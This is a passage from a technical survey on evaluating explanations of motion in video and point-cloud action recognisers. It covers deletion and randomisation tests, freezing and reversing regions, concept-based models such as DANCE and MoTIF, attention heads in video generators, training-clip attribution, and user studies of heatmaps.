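The speed models that learned nothing still had motion shares between 0.60 and 0.73. All six thickness models learned their task, yet their shares ranged from 0.55 to 0.81, overlapping with the 0.73 to 0.85 of the speed models that worked. So we couldn't tell from a share of 0.75 which cue a single unfamiliar model had learned, because the evidence comes from comparing shares between two tasks.

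Among the thickness models, the least accurate has the highest motion share, and the share falls almost steadily as accuracy rises. A model that has only partly learned thickness may still rely on the arm's motion, but six models are too few to be sure.

Wang also reports two designs that did not work. In the first, which thinned the arm instead of thickening it, P4Transformer performed at chance. The second explained the original arm in the thickness task and gave a motion share of 0.88 or 0.49, depending on whether the calculation kept only positive scores. In the final design, the two calculations agree closely for P4Transformer.

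### Deletion tests on the total score

Faithfulness tests such as deletion AUC apply to a single ranking, so Wang ranked the points by their region's total score. These are the results, with lower being better:

| Map | P4Transformer, 287 clips | PSTNet, 40 clips | Mamba4D, 40 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.902 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.713 | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.655 | – | – |
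| Attention in the last layer | 0.542 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.282 | 0.303 | 0.329 |
| Deleting one region at a time | 0.233 | 0.252 | 0.246 |
| KCA, one region at a time | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.314 |
| KCA, averaged | 0.179 | 0.217 | 0.269 |

Averaged KCA was clearly best on P4Transformer, but on the other two networks it was statistically indistinguishable from the much simpler method of deleting one region at a time. Insertion AUC was not a useful measure here, because a random order scored 0.920 on P4Transformer and averaged KCA only 0.761. The random order scored higher because scattered points still outline the whole body, while the top-ranked regions give the model just an arm or a leg.

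None of this tests the split between motion and shape. The deletion score can improve while the split becomes less accurate. When Wang replaced the static proxy with deletion, averaged KCA's deletion AUC on 40 clips improved from 0.219 to 0.126, but the same change made a pure shape model look half motion-driven.

### Randomising the weights

Wang also ran the weight-randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues on KCA, using P4Transformer and 20 clips. The rank correlation between the new and original maps fell to 0.12 when only the final classifier was randomised, and to −0.10 when the whole network was. For gradient times input, the correlation was still 0.81 with the whole network randomised, so most of that map's ranking came from the shape of the input rather than what the network had learned.

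This check is easy to pass. When Trędowicz and colleagues tried it on colour video with VideoMamba, the maps from every method they compared changed substantially. Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go further and argue that the randomisation check should not be used to rank methods. They proved that pure noise gets an almost perfect result, because noisy maps have nothing in common with each other. They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are random. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should get low attribution both before and after the later layers are randomised. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did poorly on the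 randomisation check but beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on tests that covered parts of the image. Binder helped to develop relevance propagation, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the argument about noise does not depend on that.

The drop to 0.12 shows that KCA's map does more than trace the body, but it does not make KCA better than a method whose correlation fell to 0.3. Wang tested the total score, so the check does not show whether the division into motion and geometry depends on training. The untrained speed models had motion shares of 0.60 to 0.73, which suggests that part of the division does not depend on it.

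### Freezing and reversing

Wang also edited only the region with the highest motion score in each of 40 clips. Freezing that region changed P4Transformer's prediction in 42% of the clips, and reversing its movement changed the prediction in 22%. Wang concludes that most of the motion evidence concerns whether a part moves, and less of it concerns which direction the part moves.

The gap could also have other causes. The motion score partly measures what freezing does, so picking the top region favours freezing. The dataset also includes actions that barely change in reverse, such as waving and clapping. Finally, reversal keeps every pose of the region while freezing keeps only one, so freezing would also change the output more in a network that detects a particular pose.

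Freezing can entirely miss a model's reliance on direction. Wang built an artificial task in which the direction of movement determined the class and both directions covered the same space. Reversing the moving cluster flipped the model to the opposite class in 90% of clips, while freezing it never did, because a frozen cluster contains no evidence for the opposite direction.

### Unstable and coarse maps

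A depth sensor never returns the same points twice, so a useful map should change little when the same scene is sampled again. Wang resampled 40 clips five times each. The predictions stayed the same 99% of the time, but the averaged KCA maps had a rank correlation of only 0.62 between samplings, compared with 0.92 for integrated gradients. The clustering forms new regions for each sample, so a point near a boundary can land in a different one. Averaging the scores over whole body parts raised the correlation to 0.82, and also averaging over two samplings raised it to 0.89.

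The clustering can also lose track of a part that moves fast or passes behind another. If a region starts on the hand and drifts to the chest, freezing that region no longer amounts to freezing the hand. In a "high arm wave" clip, PSTNet's motion importance fell on the raised hand, but P4Transformer's and Mamba4D's fell on the torso. Those two networks may use the torso's movement, or the regions may have drifted, so someone relying on the map would want to check the regions first.

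On P4Transformer, integrated gradients was better at finding the moving parts than KCA's motion score. It put 55% of its positive relevance on them, against 50% for KCA, and its highest-scoring point was on a moving part in 92% of clips, against 48%. KCA is at a disadvantage on the second measure because it gives every point in a region the same score. As with the optical flow test, though, a high score on either measure does not show that a map picks out motion evidence.

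### What colour video would require

An arm frozen in a depth video leaves empty space where it used to move, which is normal in a point cloud, but in a colour video it leaves a hole that has to be filled. Freezing a forearm in colour would mean outlining it in every frame, pasting its first-frame picture into all of them, painting in the wall or shirt that the moving arm had hidden, and freezing the arm's shadow too. A shapeless proxy would be even harder to make, since any patch of pixels has an outline and a colour. Nearest-frame replacement, which Vasu and colleagues use, avoids these problems by freezing everything in the frame at once.

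Tools for cutting out and painting over whole people already exist. In *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022) used them to erase the person from Kinetics-400 videos, and 74 action recognisers kept about 70% of their accuracy. When the researchers pasted people onto backgrounds from other actions, the models named the person's action 16.8% of the time and the background's action 29.5%. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) still uses these background-swapped videos to measure background bias.

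Editing the 19,877 videos took 20 hours on 20 GPUs, or about 72 seconds of GPU time per video. At that rate, painting a separate background for each of 12 regions would take roughly 14 minutes of GPU time per clip. The outlines also leave out anything the person is holding, so a frozen hand would separate from the coffee cup in it.

A manual check in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023) found that the same tools completely removed the people from 96.3% of videos. The failures involved crowds, small figures and people blurred by fast movement. Blur is a particular worry here because fast-moving parts are the ones one would want to freeze.

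Even small traces left by an edit can spoil a test, because a classifier that reacted to them would seem to be reacting to the missing motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes vehicles from road scenes to test driving models, and discards edits that leave traces such as the red glow of a removed car's tail light. *Search2Motion* (2026), which moves objects around in generated video, warns that leftover edges and shadows in the painted background persist through the whole clip.

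Freezing one part can also make a clip impossible, as when a hand stops but the cup it was lifting keeps rising. *VOID* (2026) removes an object and generates what would have happened without it, so things it was holding up fall. Generating such effects here would make the video more believable, but it would break KCA's rule that nothing outside the region may change, and a drop in the score could then come from the change in the cup's motion.

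### The nearest attempts

No published method seems to carry out all four of KCA's edits on a single part of a colour video. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, come closest to the freeze. They cut out the moving person and paste them onto an unrelated still picture, which saves them from having to reconstruct the real background. They then repeat one random frame of the result, so the person stands still in front of the same picture. On Kinetics-400 the accuracies, in percent, were:

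| Network | Original video | Person moving, new background | Person frozen, new background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T (transformer) | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 |
| TSM (convolutional) | 71.1 | 37.4 | 17.2 |

Swin-T lost more than half of its remaining accuracy when the person was frozen, and the background cannot explain the drop because it was the same still picture in both versions. People judged that 85% of the moving versions showed the right action, so the clips were still recognisable. As with any freeze, freezing the person removes the other poses as well as the motion. The test also freezes the whole person at once and averages over a dataset, so it cannot show whether the arm or the leg mattered in a given clip.

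Video generators could also supply the frozen clips. *MotionV2V* (2025) trains an editor on pairs of clips with the same content but different movement, so that a user can change an object's path and keep the scene. Before using this editing tool for explanation, one would have to run it without changing the path and confirm that the classifier's score stayed the same.

*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) searches for a new movement that changes the classifier's prediction to a target class. A generator keeps the first frame of the clip and generates the rest from random noise. The search first adjusts the noise until the generator roughly reproduces the original video, then adjusts it further until the classifier predicts the target class.

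In one case the target was "kicking", but the generated clips showed the person stepping backwards instead. Many of the training videos for that class showed two people, one kicking and the other stepping back to dodge, and the classifier had learned the dodge. A heatmap on the person's legs would hardly have exposed this mistake. However, the search took about two hours on an A100 GPU for a four-second clip. It can also redraw the whole scene after the first frame, so it does not isolate the movement of one part.

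## Explaining motion through concepts and internal components

A heatmap can highlight a forearm, but it doesn't show that the arm is moving down. One alternative is to build a classifier that bases its decisions on concepts a person can inspect, including movements. Another is to look for the parts of a network that handle motion, which researchers have done mostly in models that generate video.

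### Movements as moving skeletons

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DANCE, an action recogniser with a concept bottleneck. This layer holds one number per concept, and the final classifier receives only those numbers. DANCE has separate concepts for motion, objects and scenes. For a bench-press clip, the largest contributions came from two movements, lowering and lifting, and from the object "bench".

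The motion concepts come from the training videos:

1. Find frames where the pixels change sharply, and cut a short clip around each one.
2. Run a pose estimator to get the position of each body joint in every frame, and discard unreliable results.
3. Group similar pose sequences into clusters. Each cluster becomes one motion concept.
4. Label each training video with the clusters that its short clips belong to.

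A reader sees each motion concept as a moving stick figure, the most typical sequence in its cluster. Lee and colleagues chose figures over words because people recognise a movement easily but struggle to describe it. Objects and scenes get names, which GPT-4o supplies by listing the ones that usually accompany each action. A model trained to match videos with text then scores how well each name fits each training video.

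DANCE keeps an existing video network frozen and trains two small layers on top of it. If x is the network's summary of a clip, then

$$z = W_C\,x, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_A\,z)$$

Lee and colleagues train the first layer, $W_C$, to predict the concept labels. They then freeze it and train $W_A$ to predict the action, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight for that class, so a concept with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 2 contributes 1.6.

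The accuracy cost is small. These are the results in percent, with the same frozen network in both columns:

| Dataset | Without concepts | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| Penn Action | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| HAA-100 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| UCF-101 | 88.4 | 87.5 |

None of these datasets depends on movement as strongly as Something-Something does, so the cost there could be different.

### What a motion concept responds to

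The training label for a motion concept comes from joint positions, which leave out clothing and background, but the activation comes from x, which mixes appearance and motion. If lowering a barbell nearly always occurs near a bench in the training videos, $W_C$ can learn to predict "lowering" from the bench. The explanation would then show a moving figure even though the bench was the evidence.

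Lee and colleagues tested whether DANCE is sensitive to movement by playing a video backwards. DANCE recognised the original as a bow but classified the reversed version as a burpee, and the top motion concepts changed to ones that looked like standing up. The change must come from the order of the frames, but this is a single example. A harder test would be to freeze many clips and check whether the motion concepts switch off.

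A pose sequence contains posture as well as movement. DANCE turns each sequence into a list of coordinates before clustering. If the body were a single dot, a step from pixel 2 to pixel 3 would become (2, 3), standing still at pixel 2 would become (2, 2), and a step from pixel 7 to pixel 8 would become (7, 8). The first step is at a distance of 1 from the still dot but about 7 from the second step, which is the same movement. Measuring positions relative to the body would remove the effect of where a person stands, but a motionless raised arm could still end up near a raised arm that moves slightly.

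One experiment suggests that a motion concept can still be useful when the scene changes. Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on UCF-101 videos with altered backgrounds. For volleyball spiking, a relevant motion concept was active, but its weight for the class was zero. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes, added one, and raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. The concept is unlikely to have depended on the original background, since it helped so often, but it could still have depended on the player's pose.

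The same kind of edit can fix individual errors. DANCE misclassified a cricket shot as table tennis, largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club". Switching that concept off corrected the prediction.

### Following each concept through a clip

DANCE gives each concept one activation for the whole clip. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoTIF, which also shows when each concept mattered. MoTIF's concepts are words for objects and actions. A vision-language model generates these words from each class's name and a few of its training videos.

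MoTIF then classifies a video in four steps:

1. Divide the video into short windows, and measure how well each window matches each concept.
2. Update each concept's score in each window, using the same concept's scores in the other windows. Attention decides how much each window counts.
3. Multiply the updated scores by class weights and add them to get a class score for every window.
4. Combine the windows, giving the highest-scoring ones the most influence.

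With $Z_{t,c}$ for the updated score of concept c in window t and $W_{k,c}$ for its weight in class k, its contribution in that window is $Z_{t,c}W_{k,c}$. If $s_t$ is the window's class score, the window's share of influence is

$$\pi_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the best window dominates. Take two windows with class scores of 3 and 1, and τ = 1. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If "bow" contributes 2 in the first window and 0.5 in the second, its contribution to the whole video is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 1.82.

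Following concepts over time is more accurate than averaging them over the video, but a large gap to ordinary video networks remains on Something-Something. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Dataset | Concepts averaged over the video | MoTIF | VideoMAE V2 (no concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 75.8 | 87.5 | – |
| HMDB51 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| UCF-101 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Something-Something | 33.6 | 40.4 | 76.8 |

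VideoMAE V2 is a different network with different training, so the 36-point gap on Something-Something is not due only to the use of concepts. Letting MoTIF's concepts influence one another over time raised accuracy on that dataset by up to 10.1 points, which is a closer measure of how much using concepts lowers accuracy. The gain makes sense for actions such as putting one thing onto another, which depend on how two objects relate. Knab and colleagues normally keep the concepts separate because mixing them makes it unclear which one led to the prediction.

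The choice of underlying network matters at least as much as the concept design. On HAA-100, MoTIF scored 61.3% with one network and 89.9% with a stronger one, while DANCE scored 70.7% with its own. Because the networks differ, these figures do not show which concept design is better.

### Testing MoTIF's use of order

Knab and colleagues built an artificial task in which only the order of the frames determined the class. MoTIF scored 87.0%, but its accuracy fell to 21.1%, about chance, when they shuffled the frames, so the design can use frame order when the task requires it.

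On real videos, MoTIF mostly doesn't depend on the order of its windows. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 94.7% to about 94.5% on UCF-101 and from 30.0% to about 27% on Something-Something. Mänttäri and colleagues found that reversing whole clips hurt I3D far more on Something-Something. The tests differ, but MoTIF seems to rely much less than I3D on the order of events. Knab and colleagues similarly conclude that appearance supports many of MoTIF's predictions. Shuffling leaves the movement within each window intact, however, so the test could miss MoTIF's use of that movement.

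A concept can be named after a motion even when its score comes from a still image. Some versions of MoTIF represent each window by a single frame, so a high initial score for "pouring" can only mean that the frame looks like pouring.

On Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, removing the four most influential concepts left only 2.8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 90.9% after removing four random ones. This confirms that the classifier's predictions usually depend on a handful of concepts. The test does not show whether the number labelled "bagel" tracks bagels, because the classifier would depend on that number whatever its label.

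Changing concepts can also correct a model's wrong predictions. In one Something-Something clip, MoTIF predicted that someone was only pretending to scoop. Setting "pouring" to zero in the first window corrected the answer. In a larger test on misclassified videos, Knab and colleagues corrected 80% of the Breakfast cases and 83% of the HMDB51 cases by changing up to four concepts throughout the video. They made the changes by hand and used only cases where the right class was already among the top five, so a user who did not know the answer would probably do worse.

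### Explaining a classifier that already exists

Someone with a trained action recogniser may not want a new one. DANCE can keep most of the old network, but it replaces the final classifier, which may have relied on evidence that no concept covers. The 2.8-point drop on HAA-100 suggests that some useful evidence is lost. DANCE's motion concepts are also limited to human bodies, so they cannot represent a door swinging shut or a camera turning.

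Supporters of concept models have reasonable replies. Lee and colleagues point out that DANCE produces its explanation while making the prediction, so it doesn't need a separate search for every clip. Its concepts also need no hand labelling. Knab and colleagues blame weak concepts for part of MoTIF's accuracy gap and expect better ones to help. Adapting the underlying network to Something-Something also raised accuracy, from 37.3% to 44.8% for one version. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026), which presents another concept-based recogniser, describes concepts as complementing heatmaps rather than replacing them. That seems right, since a concept such as "pouring" doesn't show where in the frame the evidence was.

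Earlier methods looked for concepts in already trained networks. In 2023, Ji, Wang and Kato divided videos into small space-time regions, grouped similar regions into concepts, and scored how much each concept mattered to a 3D convolutional network. In 2024, Saha and colleagues adapted TCAV, which measures how a class score changes when the network's internal activity shifts towards a chosen concept. That same year, Kowal, Dave and colleagues brought automatic concept discovery to video transformers in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. Their method finds recurring patterns in a model's internal activity without labels and ranks them by their importance to the output. The team found some of the same mechanisms in models trained in different ways.

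These methods explain the original model, but they show the concepts they discover as highlighted regions without names. Lee and colleagues show Kowal's method on a baseball swing, where the highlighted regions don't make clear whether the twist of the torso, the player's uniform or the field mattered. The user has to interpret the regions, much as with a heatmap.

### Finding a motion word in a video generator

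Text-to-video generators offer another way to connect movement with words, because the user's prompt often names the movement. Most current research is on video diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a video. Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel and connect patches of the video with each other and with the words of the prompt.

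*SAVE* (2023) found that maps of the attention between each patch and a verb often miss the movement. For a roaring cat, the map for "roaring" was scattered over the neck. The paper suggests that text encoders tie motion words to static appearance because they learn mainly from still images.

Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, developed a more selective method. It also works on real videos, after adding noise and letting the generator remove it:

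1. In each frame, find the patch that best matches the chosen word.
2. Compare the internal description of that patch with those of the other patches. Similar patches get high scores.
3. For a motion word, use only the five heads in each layer whose descriptions differ most from frame to frame.
4. Average the maps over the chosen heads, layers and denoising steps.

Step 1 avoids the blur of a full attention map by using only its peak. In a test on ordinary objects, the peak landed on the right object about 95% of the time. Step 3 assumes that motion makes frames differ. Across 1,500 sampled maps, heads with greater differences between frames tended to give better motion maps (correlation 0.60).

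Jun and colleagues tested the method on 504 clips with 150 different motion words. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-pro, looked at 12 frames from each clip and scored the maps from 0 to 1. The comparison included ConceptAttention, which Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, designed to locate words in generated images. On the generator CogVideoX-5B, the scores were:

| Method | Right place | Right time | Average of five criteria |
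|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the word | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ConceptAttention | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Motion-attentive maps | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The new maps are clearly better, but timing remains weak. On the judge's scale, 0.5 means the heat peaks on the moving part in six or seven of the 12 frames. The judge is also least reliable on timing. The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* reports a correlation of 0.44 between the judge's timing scores and those of five people, compared with 0.75 for the average score. The test also used only clips with a still camera.

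Choosing heads by how much frames differ could also select a head that only marks each patch with its frame number, since that head would produce large differences even in a frozen clip. The judge gives higher scores when heat falls on moving parts, so, like the optical flow test, it cannot show that the heat represents movement rather than the moving object's appearance.

### Turning attention into arrows

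Attention between frames can also show direction, which a heatmap cannot. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, take each patch in one frame and find the patch in another frame to which it attends most. The difference between the two positions gives an arrow:

$$D(i) = g\big(\arg\max_j M_{ij}\big) - g(i)$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the attention from patch i in one frame to patch j in the other, and g gives a patch's coordinates. If a patch at (5, 3) attends most to one at (7, 3), its arrow is (2, 0), two patches to the right. Together, the arrows are called a displacement map. The map records a relation between positions in two frames, which one score per voxel leaves out.

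Jung and colleagues sorted the heads into those that mostly connect patches within a frame and those that connect matching positions across frames. They compared the arrows from both groups with optical flow computed by RAFT. The arrows from the cross-frame heads agreed better with the flow in direction and overall pattern, both in CogVideoX and a second generator, Wan. *MotionEnhancer* (2026) uses similar patterns to choose heads whose attention might help a vision-language model understand motion.

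The arrows can still be wrong, because attention matches patches that look alike. In a clip of a walking penguin, arrows taken directly from attention assigned the penguin's motion to the background. Jung and colleagues reduced such errors by also checking whether the matched patches belonged to the same kind of object. Their maps work at the scale of patches, so they still capture fine movements, such as changes in facial expression, poorly.

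### Tracking motion and causing it

A head can follow movement without affecting it, just as a speedometer follows a car's speed. Agreement with optical flow therefore does not show that the generated motion depends on the head.

Jung and colleagues also use the heads to control new videos, adjusting each video during generation until its arrows match those of a reference video. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well the motion followed the reference, the heads that connect frames scored 66.2, all heads together 63.1, and the heads that work within frames 53.6. This supports their claim that the chosen heads are useful for controlling motion. But the optimisation changes the whole video, so the scores do not show what the heads do during normal generation.

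They also disturbed the motion heads and used the result to guide generation. Across 100 videos, measured motion rose by 15%, but image quality also rose by 14%, so the heads evidently affect more than movement.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, tested the role of the verb more directly. They blanked out only the verb's internal representation throughout Wan2.1 and used a separate video model to score how clearly the action still appeared. The score fell by 1.53 for "push", 1.07 for "bite" and 0.72 for "kick", but rose by 0.10 for "punch". An attention map for "punch" could look sensible even though removing the word makes almost no difference, possibly because the text encoder had already passed some of the verb's meaning to the words around it.

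They also removed the information that tells the generator where each frame belongs in time. The videos became almost still, losing camera and background motion as well as the named action. Motion in general depends on this information, but the information does not identify any particular movement. The component in the other experiment, by contrast, can affect a specific action.

### Tracing motion to training clips

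Motive, the method in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, takes a video of something rolling and returns a ranked list of training clips that influenced how the generator handles rolling. It does not produce a map of the video, so it cannot show which region or frame mattered.

The method measures how each clip would change the generator's parameters:

1. Track the pixels in a clip, and give fast-moving places more weight.
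2. Measure the generator's error on the clip, multiplied by these weights.
3. Compute the gradient of that error, which shows how training on the clip would adjust the parameters.
4. Compare the gradient with that of the example video. Clips that push the parameters in a similar direction rank high.

With $\tilde g$ for a gradient compressed to 512 numbers and scaled to length 1, the score of training clip $v_n$ for the example $\hat v$ is

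$$I(v_n,\hat v) = \tilde g(\hat v)\cdot \tilde g(v_n)$$

A score of 1 means the compressed gradients of the clip and the example point the same way, and a negative score means the clip's gradient opposes the example's. For rolling and floating, the high-ranked clips included turbulent water and a rotating planet. The low-ranked clips were mostly still scenes, clips where only the camera moved, and cartoons.

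To save computation, Motive measures the error at only one level of noise. This is a rough approximation, and the resulting rankings had a 66% correlation with those from ten levels. Before a correction, the scores also had a 78% correlation with clip length, so long clips tended to rank high whatever they showed.

The main test was to train on the selected clips and see whether movement improved. The Motive team used 50 example videos covering ten types of motion, such as bouncing and sliding, and picked the top 10% of clips from a large collection. They then fine-tuned two versions of Wan. "Dynamic degree" is an automatic measure of how much movement the generated videos contain:

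| Training clips | Dynamic degree, Wan2.1 | Dynamic degree, Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| Random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| 10% with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| Top 10%, without motion weights | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Top 10%, with motion weights | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| All clips | 42.0 | 45.3 |

The motion weights account for more than half of Motive's gain over random selection on both models. Choosing the clips with the most movement worked less well, so comparing gradients also helps. Motion smoothness hardly changed.

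Seventeen people also compared the generated videos and preferred Motive's to the original model's in 74.1% of comparisons. The motion weights seem to help, since people preferred Motive to the version without them in 46.9% of comparisons and preferred that version in 33.1%, with the rest tied.

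## What viewers and applied studies report

An explanation should teach its reader something true about the model. Most studies of video explanations instead measure which of two explanations people prefer, which is easier to test.

### Which explanations people prefer

MoTIF can show when each concept mattered as well as which concepts mattered overall. To find out whether the timing helps, Knab and colleagues asked eight raters from outside their team to compare two explanations of the same prediction. One listed eight concepts for the whole video. The other listed four of those and four tied to a particular moment. Three people rated each of 24 pairs, giving 72 ratings. They preferred the list with time-localised concepts in 55.6% of ratings and the global list in 23.6%, and called the rest ties.

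Scoring these choices as +1, −1 and 0 gives an average of +0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.54. The preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Both lists had eight entries, so length can't explain the preference. The benefit may depend on the video. On Breakfast, the top four concepts in a window overlapped with the top four for the whole video by 67% on average. On UCF-101, whose clips are shorter and simpler, the overlap was 92%, so a time-localised list would mostly repeat the global one.

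Lee and colleagues asked people whether DANCE or another explanation better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three alternatives: a concept model with descriptions written by GPT-4o, one with attributes written by experts, and the highlighted regions of Kowal's concept discovery method.

In a second study, people saw a motion concept beside six clips that activated it strongly and rated how well the concept matched the clips. DANCE's moving stick figures averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the expert attributes and 2.3 for the GPT-4o descriptions. This is good evidence that stick figures communicate movements better than words do, but a high rating doesn't show that the clips activated the concept because of their movement.

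### Predicting and correcting a model

People can like an explanation that is wrong, so some studies give them tasks with right answers. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, recruited 160 people online to answer yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. They divided them into four groups:

- One group had only the video.
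- Another also saw an AI system's answer.
- A third saw the answer and the system's explanation, which marked the relevant stretches of video and listed the actions, objects and places detected there.
- The last saw the answer with an explanation that belonged to a different question.

The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly. People with the correct explanations made the fewest errors and worked faster than those without explanations. People with mismatched explanations made more errors than those with no explanation. They also agreed with the system less often, although its answers were the same.

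The three groups that had seen the system's answers then predicted its answers about new videos. Nourani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Accurate explanations had helped people check individual answers but had not measurably improved their ability to predict new ones.

A follow-up, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), found the same gap between using a system and understanding it. In the study, 110 students used a similar tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules, then predicted whether the system would match particular frames to a query. Their accuracy was 59.9% with explanations and 60.1% without, when guessing would get 50%. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions, and they rated the marked stretches of video as the most helpful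 part of the explanation.

These studies provide little evidence about motion. In the 2020 system, one network labels each frame separately and a second layer relates the labels over time, so the system could detect "cut" from a knife resting on an orange. The predictions in the follow-up also used still frames, so they didn't test whether anyone understood how the system handled movement.

Heatmaps have helped people find a different kind of mistake. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two AI agents play Breakout. One had learned to rely on extra "hint pixels" on the screen. After watching the plain video, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was mainly using the ball. After watching the same video with a heatmap, 67.7% named the hint pixels. The students always saw the plain version first, so a second viewing may have helped a little. But a heatmap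 is well suited to this mistake because it has a specific location on the screen. A heatmap can't show whether a model relies on pose rather than movement, because both put heat on the same arm.

Raters preferred MoTIF's time-localised information, but it was less useful for correcting the model's errors. When Knab and colleagues edited concepts by hand to fix misclassified videos, edits applied throughout the video corrected at least 80% of cases, while edits limited to single windows corrected only 20% on Breakfast and 30% on HMDB51. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an edit to one window is a smaller change.

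A more relevant test for motion would show people an explanation, ask them whether the model would keep its answer if the clip were frozen, and then run the model on the frozen clip to check their predictions. None of the studies above asked this question.

### Comparing displays of the same map

There is little evidence on whether a row of frames, an animation or a space-time block is easiest to understand, and direct comparisons using the same attribution map are hard to find. The closest is a small study in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues, 2022), in which 34 people rated only how helpful they found four ways of drawing the same heatmaps on manipulated videos of faces. The study did not measure which format lets people locate an event most accurately, or whether any of them leads people to see motion evidence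 that isn't there.

A fair comparison would also have to keep the colour scale fixed. If the highest relevance is 0.8 in one frame and 0.08 in the next, scaling each frame separately gives both a bright red patch, while scaling the whole clip together leaves the second frame almost blank. A viewer could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the format.

*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains models that diagnose depression from video, scales its maps over the whole clip. The maps were very smooth, unlike the speckled ones common for still images. They also show absolute values, so evidence for and against a diagnosis gets the same colour. Both choices make the maps easier to look at, but neither helps the viewer determine whether the model used a facial movement or a fixed expression.

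### Heatmaps of a beating heart

Medical video is a harder case because the object of interest never stops moving. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (Noh and Chan, 2026) proposes four ways to measure how heatmaps change in heart ultrasound. The networks it studies outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

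They compared a U-Net, which sees one frame at a time, with a version that uses a convolutional LSTM to combine five frames. They applied Grad-CAM to both. For the five-frame network, they made maps at three layers: before it combines the frames, just after, and near the final output. The four measures are:

- **Consistency**, the correlation between neighbouring heatmaps.
- **Centroid motion**, the distance that the centre of the heat moves between frames.
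- **Chamber overlap**, the share of the heat that lies inside the ventricle.
- **Frame overlap**, the area that the hottest regions of two neighbouring frames share, divided by their combined area.

With $H_t$ for the heatmap of frame t and $c_t$ for its centre, the first two are

$$C = \frac14\sum_{t=1}^{4}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1}),\qquad M=\frac14\sum_{t=1}^{4}\lVert c_{t+1}-c_t\rVert$$

Noh and Chan trained a separate five-frame network for each of five spacings between frames. In this table, the first number is for consecutive frames and the second for frames ten apart:

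| Map | Consistency | Centroid motion | Chamber overlap | Frame overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, output | 0.991 / 0.890 | 0.6 / 2.3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Five-frame network, near output | 0.997 / 0.918 | 0.4 / 1.7 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.79 |
| Five-frame network, before combining | 0.179 / 0.105 | 19.9 / 21.8 | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Five-frame network, after combining | 0.309 / 0.267 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 |

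Near the output, both networks' maps stay steadily on the chamber. Deeper inside the five-frame network, the heat jumps around. Noh and Chan conclude that they can't tell from their measures whether these jumps come from useful changes in the network's features or from an unstable explanation.

The map can plausibly change between frames for two reasons. The ventricle contracts and relaxes, so a map that accurately follows its wall must change, and the network's memory holds different information after each frame. But Grad-CAM can also produce a large change in the map from a tiny change in its weights. For example, one feature map might be active at the left wall and another at the right. Grad-CAM gives them weights of +0.01 and −0.01 in one frame, and −0.01 and +0.01 in the next. After it discards negative totals and the software rescales the colours, all the heat moves from the left wall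 to the right, although each weight has changed by only 0.02.

The U-Net is a useful control, though the paper doesn't use it as one. It outlines each frame separately, so it cannot use motion. Its heat also moves, and moves further when the frames are further apart, as expected if it follows the chamber. A moving heatmap therefore isn't evidence that a network uses heart movement, even when the explanation is stable.

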